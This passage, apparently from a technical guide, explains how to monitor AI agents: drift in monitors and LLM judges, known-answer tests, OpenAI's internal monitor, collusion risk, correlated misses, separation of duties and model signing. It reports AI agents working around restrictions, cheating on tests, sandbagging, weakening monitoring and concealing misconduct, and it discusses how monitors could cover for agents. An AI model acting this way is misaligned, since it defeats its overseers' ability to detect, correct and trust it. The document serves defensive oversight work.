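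Other hospitals also got lower figures than Epic reported. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found a combined AUC of 65% across three outside studies. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at individual sites ranged from 47%, which is worse than guessing, to 83%. These differences are between sites, so they do not show a decline over time either.

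If a monitor used to work, its operators can look for what changed and perhaps undo it, but if it never worked, they need a different monitor. A firm that first tests its monitor after two years and finds a detection rate of 60% can't tell whether the monitor got worse or was always that poor. Firms should therefore measure the detection rate when they install a monitor and keep the result for comparison.

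### How the revised model performs

Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, while the old version scored the same patients in the background. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version.

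The researchers set each site's threshold so that the model would catch 60% of the sepsis cases it scored. But the model is unreliable in the first hour without a blood count, so they left out patients who developed sepsis before there was one. Multiplying coverage by the detection rate gives the share of all cases caught, in the last column:

| Health system | Threshold | Alerts that were correct | Sepsis cases left out | Share of all cases caught |
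|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory | 37 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

The thresholds differ so much that a hospital could not safely copy another's. Michigan would miss more sepsis cases with MetroHealth's threshold of 35 than with its own. A company that buys an AI monitor has the same reason to test the vendor's recommended threshold on its own agents.

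False alarms remain a burden. If every score above the threshold counted as an alert, staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that preceded sepsis within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced the number of alerts but did not make the remaining ones more accurate.

The model's alerts could also have influenced which patients the validation counted as having sepsis, a problem that could affect any monitor whose alerts people act on. The validation counted a patient as having suspected infection if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert might prompt them to do both, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted correctly. The researchers found no significant change in the sepsis rate after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

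Epic told the researchers that 95 healthcare organizations with 731 hospitals used the new version as of August 2025, but that more than 100 organizations still used the old one.

### When the patients changed

The COVID-19 pandemic tested how the alarm's first version responded to a sudden change in patients. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts at hospitals in four health systems, including at most one per patient per day.

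| | Three weeks before the first COVID case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The hospitals had canceled planned surgeries, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which can explain why a larger share of them triggered alerts. But the total number of alerts also rose by 43%, even though there were a third fewer patients. Nurses at Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

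The researchers did not measure whether the alerts had become less accurate. If 12% of the 1,363 daily alerts were correct, as in the earlier Michigan study, about 164 patients a day had sepsis; if 30% were correct, about 409 did. The model would be much more useful in the second case, but the alert count would be the same. Even correct alerts might have prompted the wrong care, since many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

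### Three sources of drift

A monitor's accuracy can change for three reasons:

| What changes | At a hospital | At the insurance firm | Effect on the number of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The watched activity | COVID patients arrive and planned surgery stops | The agents start moving tables between databases, which can look like deletion | May rise or fall |
| The monitor | Epic's second version replaces the first | The vendor updates the model, or an engineer edits the prompt | May rise or fall |
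| The meaning of a correct verdict | Researchers define sepsis by organ damage instead of billing codes | A new rule forbids deleting archived tables without a backup | None |

Suppose the firm's monitor normally raises 1,000 alerts a month, and one month it raises 1,400. The agents may be misbehaving more, or doing harmless work that looks suspicious, or the vendor may have made the monitor stricter. The count alone doesn't show which. The count can also stay steady when the monitor has changed. If the number of sessions doubles while an update halves the false alarm rate, the firm will still see about 1,000 alerts, and bad sessions are too rare for missed ones to noticeably change the total.

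The new backup rule would be the hardest change to see. The monitor would read the same kinds of session and give the same verdicts as before, but some sessions like those it correctly passed last month would now be violations. Hospitals have a similar difficulty because sepsis has several definitions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the accuracy of Epic's second version, and how much warning it gave, varied considerably with the definition used.

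Measuring the activity directly instead of counting alerts helps only if the measure is specific enough. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes a test on online comments in which a measure of overall change stayed below its alarm level. Over the same period, the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by about three percentage points, and the classifier became more likely to miss toxic comments.

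### New versions of the same judge

Software companies and researchers often use language models as judges to grade answers, papers or other models' work. A monitor model does a similar job. Several recent studies have measured how much a judge's verdicts change when its developer releases a new version. Most of these studies cover matters of opinion, such as the quality of a research paper, so a monitor's verdicts on clear misconduct might change less.

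*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest changes. Guo gave 20 models the same instructions and the same papers from the ICLR 2027 machine learning conference. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, rated 82% of the main sample good enough to accept. Opus 5.5, released in September, accepted 12%. The three versions in between accepted 46%, 54% and 17%, so not every new version was stricter than the last. Human reviewers gave an accepting score in 31% of their reviews, far from the rates of both the first and last versions.

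Random variation can't explain the difference. On the 22 papers that Guo could compare directly, Opus 5.5 changed 15 decisions from accept to reject and none from reject to accept. If changes in both directions were equally likely, all 15 would go the same way only about once in 16,000 tries. Running either version a second time changed only one decision. In a larger random sample of 183 papers, the share accepted fell by 52 percentage points.

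Guo told both versions that the conference accepts about 30% of papers, but this did not fix the problem. Opus 4.6 accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%, partly because the newer version found more to criticize. After Guo had the reviews rewritten in neutral language, those by Opus 5.5 listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. Another model judged that the papers' text supported most of the criticisms from both. A new monitor could likewise be better at noticing problems and still overwhelm the reviewers, because the firm had chosen its threshold for the old one.

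Newer versions are not always stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, fixed their methods in advance and had successive versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They found three kinds of change, each with its own remedy:

- Qwen 3.6 scored proposals somewhat higher than Qwen 3.5 across the board. A firm can largely correct the average by recalibrating the scores, although individual proposals still change places.
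- Gemma 4 scored weak proposals lower than Gemma 3 did and strong ones higher. No single adjustment can correct for that, so the firm has to score its cases again with the new version or keep the old one.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific assessment of each one, and its lists of defects still distinguished good proposals from bad. Only the final score had stopped being informative, and a firm should not use such a judge.

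The monitor's explanations looked normal in the Mistral case, so someone who checks a monitor by reading a few of them could miss the change. Before a new version goes into use, Zhang and Yang propose auditing it with about 200 calls on test cases to find out which kind of change has happened. They later tried the audit on the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, where it correctly indicated that the new version was stricter but could still distinguish good proposals from bad.

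Some updates change a model's accuracy very little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive releases of MiniMax's models on collections of human judgments. Accuracy on the pairwise comparisons changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine differences was statistically significant. But verdicts can change even when accuracy stays the same. If a new version fixes ten errors and makes ten new ones, the firm is exposed to ten mistakes that the old version didn't make.

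Keeping the version fixed does not make verdicts fully repeatable either. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the randomness setting at zero. Depending on the judge and the test, between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed between runs. Ayyagari did not establish the cause but suspects the way cloud services group and route requests. The main judge still ranked the top models in the same order every time, because the changes largely averaged out. Averaging protects a monitor less, because each verdict concerns a single session, which may contain the year's only serious incident.

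A firm may not know that its judge has changed. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that providers can retire or update models without notice, so it recommends testing judges repeatedly. The problem is older than today's language models. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Pozzobon that scores from Perspective API, which rates how toxic a comment is, had changed enough over time to alter the ranking of the models it was used to compare.

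### A hundred known cases

The simplest way to detect a change in the monitor is to repeat the same known-answer tests. Suppose the insurance firm runs 100 known bad sessions through its monitor every week. The monitor normally catches 90. The standard error, which measures how far the result typically varies by chance, is:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points

A week with 87 catches means little, because 87 or fewer would happen by chance about one week in five. A fall to 80 is a drop of more than three standard errors and would happen by chance about once in 500 weeks, so the firm should look for a cause.

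This formula assumes that the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each case, but it probably always catches some and always misses others, so results on a fixed set will vary by less than 3 points. The firm can measure the actual variation by running the set several times in one day. It should also record which cases changed. Losing ten catches and gaining none points to a weaker monitor, while losing 15 and gaining five suggests that the monitor now detects different things.

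Detecting smaller changes takes a larger test set. The firm needs 400 cases to halve the standard error to 1.5 points. The formula is misleading for small groups. If the monitor catches all ten cases in one category, the formula gives a standard error of zero, but a monitor that catches only 75% of such cases would still catch all ten about one time in 18. The set also needs harmless sessions, because a monitor that flagged everything would catch all 100 bad ones.

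Frequent testing causes false alarms. If the firm investigates whenever the monitor catches 83 or fewer, chance alone will trigger about one investigation a year. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested the common practice of checking for a significant difference after every new result. In trials on one dataset where nothing had changed, this practice raised a false alarm 75% of the time. Li's own method, which accounts for the repeated checks, did so 3% of the time.

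Li also used a fixed set of items that people had already rated to tell whether the judge or the product it was judging had changed. The current judge rescores these items at regular intervals. The product can't affect them, so if their scores move, the judge must have changed. When its alerts jump from 1,000 to 1,400, the insurance firm could use the same test to find out whether the agents or the monitor changed.

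The size of the rated set made a large difference. Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which scored slightly more generously. With 200 rated items, one of which was rescored after every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 trials on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items, rescored a quarter as often, it detected the change in four of 60 trials on each dataset. A small set can also lead to the wrong diagnosis. When Li tested a larger, artificial change in the judge, the small set responded too slowly, and the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 trials on the first dataset.

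### Why the test set goes stale

Rerunning a fixed set of test cases can reveal a change in the monitor, but not in the activity it monitors. The first Epic model was a formula with fixed coefficients, so it always gave the same record the same score. If Michigan had saved 100 sepsis records from 2019 and run them again in April 2020, the model would have passed as usual, even though the hospital paused its alerts that month.

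The insurance firm's saved sessions come from last year's agents, which used last year's tools. If new agents can send payments and the saved sessions include no bad payments, the monitor could miss every bad payment and still score 90% on the saved set. Engineers can also make the set less useful by adjusting the monitor's prompt until the monitor passes, because the prompt may then work better on those 100 cases than on new ones.

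Test cases can also end up in a model's training data. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of papers from the previous year's conference and asked who had written them. It named the correct first author all 27 times it gave a name. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the decided papers it said it recognized, when Guo would have expected it to accept about five. A monitor that has seen a test case and its verdict may pass the test from memory, so the firm should keep its cases private and retire any that become public.

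The remedy is to label new sessions regularly. The firm could read some recent alerts to see how many are correct, and some sessions that scored just below the threshold, where misses are more likely. Reading a random sample would find misses more slowly, because at ten bad sessions per million, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of containing any. To test for misses that score near zero, staff can use the current agents to create new bad sessions in a copy of the database. The people who label all these sessions should not see the monitor's output first, because it may sway their labels.

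Each check responds to different changes:

| Source of drift | Old cases with their old labels | New sessions with new labels |
|---|---|---|
| The watched activity changes | No change | Accuracy may fall |
| The monitor changes | Results may change | Accuracy may change |
| The meaning of a correct verdict changes | No change until somebody relabels the cases | Accuracy may fall |

Human labels vary too. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their second ratings agreed only moderately with their first, at 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which could have been chance. Deciding whether an agent deleted the wrong table should be easier than rating an idea, but some agent sessions will be just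 as debatable.

The firm can check its reviewers by mixing some old cases into each new batch without marking them. If the reviewers disagree with last year's labels, the firm should find out whether its rules have changed or its reviewers have become stricter, and relabel the old set if necessary, before blaming the monitor.

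## What OpenAI's GPT-5.4 monitor has to be trusted for

In March 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that reads the work of the coding agents its own staff use. The company built it on GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its own models, so a model closely related to the agents was selecting which of their sessions a person would see. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), these agents can access some company systems, read the code behind safeguards and in some cases try to change it.

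### What the monitor read and whom it alerted

In standard internal setups, the monitor received the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought and every tool call and result. It checked for behavior that did not fit the user's intent or broke internal security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it assigned a category and severity level, and it sent suspicious cases to people for review. Staff saw only the conversations that looked problematic, which OpenAI considers a privacy benefit.

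The delay could be much longer than 30 minutes, because the review began only after the session ended. If an agent deleted the wrong tables ten minutes into a three-hour session, the monitor might not report it until 3 hours and 20 minutes later. OpenAI said that faster reviews would improve security and could eventually allow actions to be checked before they are taken.

The company had run the system for five months:

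| | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions monitored | Tens of millions |
| Alerts at the highest severity level | None from real conversations |
| Alerts at moderate severity | About 1,000 conversations, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests |
| Traffic outside the monitor's coverage | Less than 0.1%, mostly custom or local setups |

The highest alert level is for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goal. Members of the Safety Oversight team and the Security Incident Response and Investigation team reviewed the moderate alerts.

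Most of what they found was less dramatic. The models sometimes worked around restrictions too readily to finish a user's task, especially if the wording of the request pushed them toward it. In one case, OpenAI's instructions to the agent had encouraged the behavior. After OpenAI rewrote them, similar incidents became less frequent but did not stop.

### What zero alerts can show

OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many real cases the monitor missed, so the absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret. If the monitor caught 90% of scheming sessions, it would have only a 1% chance of missing both of two such sessions, so zero alerts would be good evidence that there were hardly any. If it caught 10%, it would still have a 5% chance of missing all of 28 sessions.

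OpenAI had one comparison, with the interactions that employees separately reported. The monitor had flagged all of them, along with others that nobody had reported. If there had been 30 employee reports, flagging all 30 would support a detection rate of at least about 90%. That rate would apply only to behavior that a busy programmer notices without help, and scheming is by definition behavior that the model tries to hide.

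OpenAI also tested the monitor on agents that tried to sabotage code changes, and it caught them all. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI cautioned that this test is easier for the monitor than real use in several ways.

### From one reviewer to several layers

By October 2026 the single reviewer had become one part of a larger system. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response:

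- activation probes, which are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it works instead of the text it writes;
- a model-based reviewer, the layer most like the March monitor;
- an investigative agent;
- an automated investigation.

OpenAI now tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people attack the monitors to find weaknesses. These methods could help supply the number missing from March. Auditing sessions that the monitor passed can find misses that no employee reported, if the auditor can recognize them.

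According to the commentary *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, monitored internal use in July 2026 exposed unwanted behavior that OpenAI's evaluations had missed, so the company paused internal access while it built new safeguards. OpenAI has also extended monitoring to some of its customers' traffic and advises keeping human approval for consequential actions. In November, it announced that outside groups would assess its monitoring.

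### A model that watches its relatives

Readers of the March disclosure soon objected to using the same model as both agent and monitor. A company monitors its agents because it does not fully trust them, and a monitor built on the same model seems to deserve no more trust. If GPT-5.4 began to scheme, a GPT-5.4 monitor might leave the scheming out of its reports.

An OpenAI researcher who worked on the system replied that collusion between models is a real concern that the company needs to watch for and measure. The researcher thought that, on balance, it makes sense for now to use the most powerful models as monitors, partly because the misbehavior OpenAI mostly sees is an obsession with completing the task, or with seeming to. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, read each session.

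The reply is partly convincing, because an over-eager model working as a monitor would have the task of finding misbehavior. It would gain nothing by protecting an agent in another session, and would be more likely to flag too much. But OpenAI's view of what its models do wrong rests partly on its monitors' reports, which would be unreliable if the monitors were protecting agents. That view is therefore weak evidence that they aren't. Not everyone finds over-eagerness reassuring, either. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems* approves of monitoring as an extra layer of defense, but treats a model that circumvents its instructions to finish a task as fundamentally misaligned.

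The objection also runs together several things that can go wrong. In the insurance firm's case, where an agent deletes live tables along with archived ones, they would look like this:

| What the firm relies on | How the monitor could let it down | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | It fails to notice that some of the tables are live | Known bad sessions |
| Not working against the firm | It notices, and marks the session harmless anyway | Known bad sessions, if the monitor cannot tell them from real ones |
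| Mistakes that differ from the agent's | It misreads the instruction in the same way as the agent | Sessions in which this agent really did go wrong |

A firm could get good results on the first row and learn very little about the other two. Bad sessions written by an engineer will mostly contain mistakes a person would think of, and a model's own mistakes may differ.

Control researchers design safeguards to work even if an agent is trying to defeat them. In their field, a trusted monitor is a model that its operators assume is not working against them. Operators can base this assumption on the model being too weak to scheme or on evidence that it behaves well. The assumption covers only the middle row of the table.

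### Too weak to scheme

To cover for an agent on purpose, a monitor would have to recognize what the agent was doing, prefer that the agent succeed, and write a verdict that reviewers would believe. It would also have to behave normally whenever it might be facing a test. A small model that can't plan that far ahead is unlikely to manage this, whatever goals it learned in training.

OpenAI did not trust its monitor on this ground, since it deliberately chose a powerful model. A model does not become less able to scheme when its maker releases a better one, so OpenAI's older models do not qualify just because they are old. GPT-5.4 is now several releases behind. If it was capable of scheming in March, it still is, and it is now a weaker monitor relative to the agents because it is less able to follow newer agents' work.

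A monitor can catch a much smaller share of bad sessions as agents take on more complicated work, even if the monitor itself doesn't change. For example, a monitor might catch 90% of bad sessions when the work is simple and 40% when it is complicated. If a tenth of the bad sessions involve complicated work, it catches 85% overall. If more capable agents raise that share to half, it catches 65%. The sessions that are hardest to judge are also likely to be the ones in which an agent can do the most damage.

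The weak monitor has some advantages, since it can take its time, see the result as well as the plan, and read the agent's reasoning. It may also be possible to train a small model specifically for this work. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to question other models and uncover behaviors that the researchers had planted in those models' instructions. After training, it scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also did well on harder targets, models that had acquired their hidden behaviors through training.

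Questioning a model differs from reading its logs, but the result suggests that a monitor can become a better auditor without becoming a more capable model overall. But under two simpler scoring schemes, the auditor learned in training to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations. They also had to include targets with nothing hidden to keep false accusations low, and these made up half of the training in their best version.

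Activation probes are another way around the problem. A probe is far too simple to scheme, yet it draws on everything the agent has computed, so as the agent becomes more capable, the probe doesn't fall behind in quite the same way. But probes learn from examples, so they may miss misbehavior unlike those examples. OpenAI uses probes as the first of its four layers.

### Evidence that a model behaves well

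Trust in a capable monitor has to rest on a record of good behavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company collects evidence through fixed sets of tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to provoke bad behavior. It also explains where each falls short. For example, a model may recognize a test and behave differently in it.

Sample size also limits what tests can show. If a model behaves well in 1,000 tests, we can be 95% confident that its lapse rate in similar situations is below 0.3%. A monitor that reads 20 million sessions could still lapse up to 60,000 times. The 0.3% limit also doesn't apply to situations unlike the tests, which matters because OpenAI's models had been through its evaluations before the July pause.

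Monitoring in real use avoids some of these problems, but using GPT-5.4 to monitor itself makes the argument circular. If GPT-5.4 reads millions of GPT-5.4 sessions and finds no scheming, that is evidence of good behavior only for someone who already trusts GPT-5.4 as a monitor. A human or a different model has to supply at least part of the evidence. The model's written reasoning is another source, although OpenAI accidentally let graders see the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking.

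When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, its estimate of the length of task the model could handle ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the model's cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the cheating rate was the highest of any publicly tested model.

METR nevertheless took some comfort from OpenAI's reports of such conduct. A company that detects and reports fairly open misbehavior has shown that it can notice some of it, and might notice worse misbehavior too. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, which also had early access, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may have been worse at recognizing tests, or it may have recognized them without writing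 that down. In the second case, its good conduct in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves outside them, and so are the results of any known-answer tests of it as a monitor.

### How well models review other models' work

Reviewing agents with AI is hard to avoid, despite its faults. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. A person reading 250 words a minute would need around 50 hours to read one million tokens. METR used AI models instead and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

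The reviewers were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the record for cheating. METR (2026) found that they often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. This may be because the agents also came from OpenAI, but a long, confident account of why an action was necessary might persuade some people and models from any company.

That finding complicates the otherwise good case for showing a monitor the agent's reasoning. METR (2025) assembled 10,919 transcripts from 21 models and asked other models to find reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task, and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of cases with a 5% false alarm rate, and access to the reasoning was key to detecting sandbagging. A company could try to get the benefits of both approaches by giving one monitor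 the full record and another only the actions.

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported a higher figure, saying that GPT-5 had caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' logs, although subtle cases could slip through. The detection rate for sandbagging was 71% to 81%, and all the sandbagging cases were synthetic. The article is very probably about the study by Hall and Thompson, which starts from the same $400,000 investigation.

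The monitor raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so about 40% of its alerts were correct. If the misbehavior were ten times rarer and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 6% would be correct.

Monitoring OpenAI's internal traffic is much harder than the task in either study. A 5% false alarm rate on 20 million sessions would produce a million false alarms, but OpenAI reported about 1,000 alerts at moderate severity. Its monitor must therefore use a much stricter threshold for alerts at that level, which usually lowers the detection rate. Neither the 80% to 90% nor the 98% can therefore substitute for the detection rate that OpenAI could not measure.

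The evidence so far on whether monitors favor agents from their own model family is more encouraging. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave agents machine learning tasks with optional shortcuts planted in them, and used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge which runs had cheated. Because the agents included models from both judges' families, GLM-5.2, a model from an outside family, judged all 1,258 runs again as a check. It agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of them and with Claude on 93.5%. It labeled 59.5% of the runs as reward hacking, compared with an average of 57.1% for the two original judges.

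The high agreement makes a large bias toward models from a judge's own family unlikely, at least when the researchers know which shortcut to look for. The gap of 2.4 percentage points, or about 30 runs, could mean that the original judges were slightly lenient toward their own families, or just that GLM-5.2 is slightly stricter with all models. The high agreement could also mean that all three models missed the same runs.

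The monitor most closely related to an agent is the agent itself. *BAITBENCH* also asked agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it and to write a short justification. This made no difference to how often they cheated, which was in about 56% of runs both without this step (35 of 63) and with it (40 of 71).

### When two monitors miss the same cases

Adding a second monitor is the natural remedy for the misses of the first, and OpenAI says it uses several. How much this helps depends on whether they miss different cases. If two monitors each miss a share *p* of the bad sessions, then

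P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both monitors always miss the same sessions. With *p* at 10%, independence gives 1%. A correlation of 0.5 gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between the misses | Share that both miss | Extra sessions the second monitor catches, per 1,000 bad ones |
|---|---|---|
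| 0 | 1% | 90 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45 |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18 |
| 1 | 10% | 0 |

A much weaker second monitor can therefore be the better choice. If it misses half of all bad sessions, but independently of the first monitor, the joint miss rate falls to 5%, slightly lower than with the excellent monitor at a correlation of 0.5. However, the weaker monitor is likely to raise more false alarms.

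Older models from the same company probably fall in the middle of the table, since they share methods and much of their training data with the newer ones. Related models can be wrong about the same cases, as when the jury of three OpenAI models accepted 30 of 34 incorrect security analyses.

A firm can estimate the correlation by running both monitors on the same known bad sessions. If each misses 30 out of 300, independent monitors would share about three of those misses, and monitors with a correlation of 0.5 would share 16 or 17. The sessions have to come from a source other than the two monitors' own alerts, because a collection built from those alerts contains no session that both missed and makes the monitors look more independent than they are.

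The same reasoning applies to a monitor and the agent it watches, and here the effect can be larger than people expect. Suppose one instruction in ten is confusing, and a model misreads 50% of the confusing ones and 1% of the rest. It misreads 5.9% of instructions overall. When an agent built on this model goes wrong, however, the instruction is a confusing one about 85% of the time. A monitor built on the same model then reads it afresh and has about a 43% chance of making the same mistake:

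0.85 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.01 ≈ 0.43

A general test would measure the monitor's error rate at 5.9%, and the firm would not know that the rate is seven times higher in sessions where the agent has misunderstood its instructions. This can happen even if neither the agent nor the monitor is scheming. An equally good monitor that finds different instructions confusing would have an error rate near 5.9% in those sessions too.

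### Who can change the monitor

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened internal monitoring while doing coding tasks, ABC News reported. Accountants guard against this kind of problem with separation of duties, the rule that the clerk who sends payments should not also keep the only record of them. Applied to an agent, the rule means that the account it works under should not be able to edit the monitor's prompt or threshold, delete the monitor's records or turn off its alerts.

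The rule helps even if the agent means no harm. An agent told to make a program faster may remove the monitor because it slows the program down. The rule also keeps the evidence useful. If the agent can alter the log, reviewers learn nothing from an empty alert queue, because it looks the same whether the agent behaved well or not.

Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, put the point in economic terms. In the standard theory of enforcement, a penalty deters misconduct when its size, multiplied by the chance of incurring it, exceeds the gain. If an auditor checks one session in 100, the penalty has to be more than 100 times the gain. That is often impossible with people, because nobody can pay a fine larger than everything they own. An AI company has no such limit, because it decides how heavily training penalizes misconduct. Rare checks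 can then be enough, but only if the evidence survives the agent's attempts to conceal it and the agent cannot learn in advance which sessions the auditor will check.

If concealment succeeds half the time, the penalty in the example has to double. If it always succeeds, no penalty is large enough, because the agent is never penalized. Gans and Holden conclude that the company must then either make misconduct less rewarding, for example by giving the agent credit for stopping, or make concealment harder. They also find that stronger auditing leaves the remaining violations better hidden. These results are theoretical and apply to agents that understand how they are scored and respond to it. Real agents may be less calculating.

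A company can send each record straight to a store where the agent's account can add entries but not change them. It can also run the monitor under a separate account and have a person approve any change to the monitor. The agents should probably not be able to read the monitor's settings either, since knowing what it checks would help them avoid it. OpenAI's internal agents could inspect some of this material in March.

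All this is a lot of work at a company where agents write much of the code, because engineers have to maintain the monitor themselves or check every line an agent contributes. They will be tempted to let an AI reviewer do the checking. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious release and to approve it. If one copy of a model proposes a change to the monitor and another copy approves it, the approval may likewise not be independent, even though it comes from a separate account.

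## What signing a monitor model proves

After a firm approves a monitor, it needs to know whether the model on its server is still the one it approved. If the firm holds the model's files, it can check this with a digital signature. The signature can't show that the model is accurate, and it helps much less when a vendor runs the model on its own computers.

Signing a model works much like signing other software, except that a model can consist of many files and take up more than 100 gigabytes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), which develops shared security tools, therefore set out a format called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) in June 2025. The format treats all of a model's files as a single unit, whatever their type or size (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*).

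### One changed weight file

Suppose the insurance firm buys a monitor as a folder of four files. Two hold the weights, one holds settings, and one is a tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces the model reads. The vendor and the firm go through five steps:

1. The vendor computes a hash of each file.
2. It lists every file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all four files.
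4. It ties the signature to an identity, using a key, a certificate or an account login.
5. The firm checks the signature and the identity, hashes its own copies of the files, and loads the model only if they match the manifest.

The signature sits in a separate file, so the vendor can sign the model without altering it. The vendor can sign with a login through Sigstore, a set of free signing tools that replaces long-lived keys with certificates that expire within minutes.

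Now suppose somebody with access to the firm's server changes one number in the second weight file from 0.031 to 0.032. The hashes below are invented and shortened:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the firm's server |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | 3f9a1c | 3f9a1c |
| Tokenizer | b07e42 | b07e42 |
| Weights, part 1 | 91d5e8 | 91d5e8 |
| Weights, part 2 | c46a0b | 7e12f9 |

Verification fails even though the file's name and size haven't changed. The firm can use the comparison to identify the changed file, but not to determine whether the change matters or who made it. A faulty disk could produce the same result as an intruder.

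Other changes have different outcomes:

| What somebody does | What happens at verification |
|---|---|
| Puts the new hash in the manifest | The vendor's signature no longer matches the manifest |
| Signs the new manifest under another identity | Verification fails only if the firm insists on the vendor's identity |
| Installs an older model that the vendor signed | Verification passes, unless the firm also checks which version it approved |
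| Alters the model before the vendor signs it | Verification passes |

The firm therefore has to decide whose signature to accept. The documentation for the reference software, Sigstore's *model_signing*, provides default settings for hashing and signing but none for verification, because no default would suit everyone.

### When to sign and when to verify

SolarWinds came to sign malware in the way described in the last row of that table. For this reason, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, recommends signing as early as possible. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) advises signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Fine-tuning the model later or converting it to a more compact format produces different files, which need a new signature.

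The best time for the firm to verify the model is just before the server loads it into memory, because somebody could alter the files after an earlier check. A server that hashes one gigabyte a second would need more than two minutes to check the 131-gigabyte signed model shown in NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OMS software can speed this up by hashing several files at once or dividing very large files into parts.

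Checking a model's signature when it loads verifies only the files on disk. If the server loaded the model last month and has been running since, the firm knows that the files were correct then, but not what is in the server's memory today.

The firm also has to decide what to do about files that the vendor never signed. NVIDIA also uses OMS to sign agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends strict verification, which fails if anyone has added a file since the signing. Under the same rule, a stray note from an engineer would stop the monitor from loading, so staff may be tempted to turn on the option to ignore unsigned files. An intruder could exploit that by adding a file, if the monitor's software automatically loads whatever it finds in the folder.

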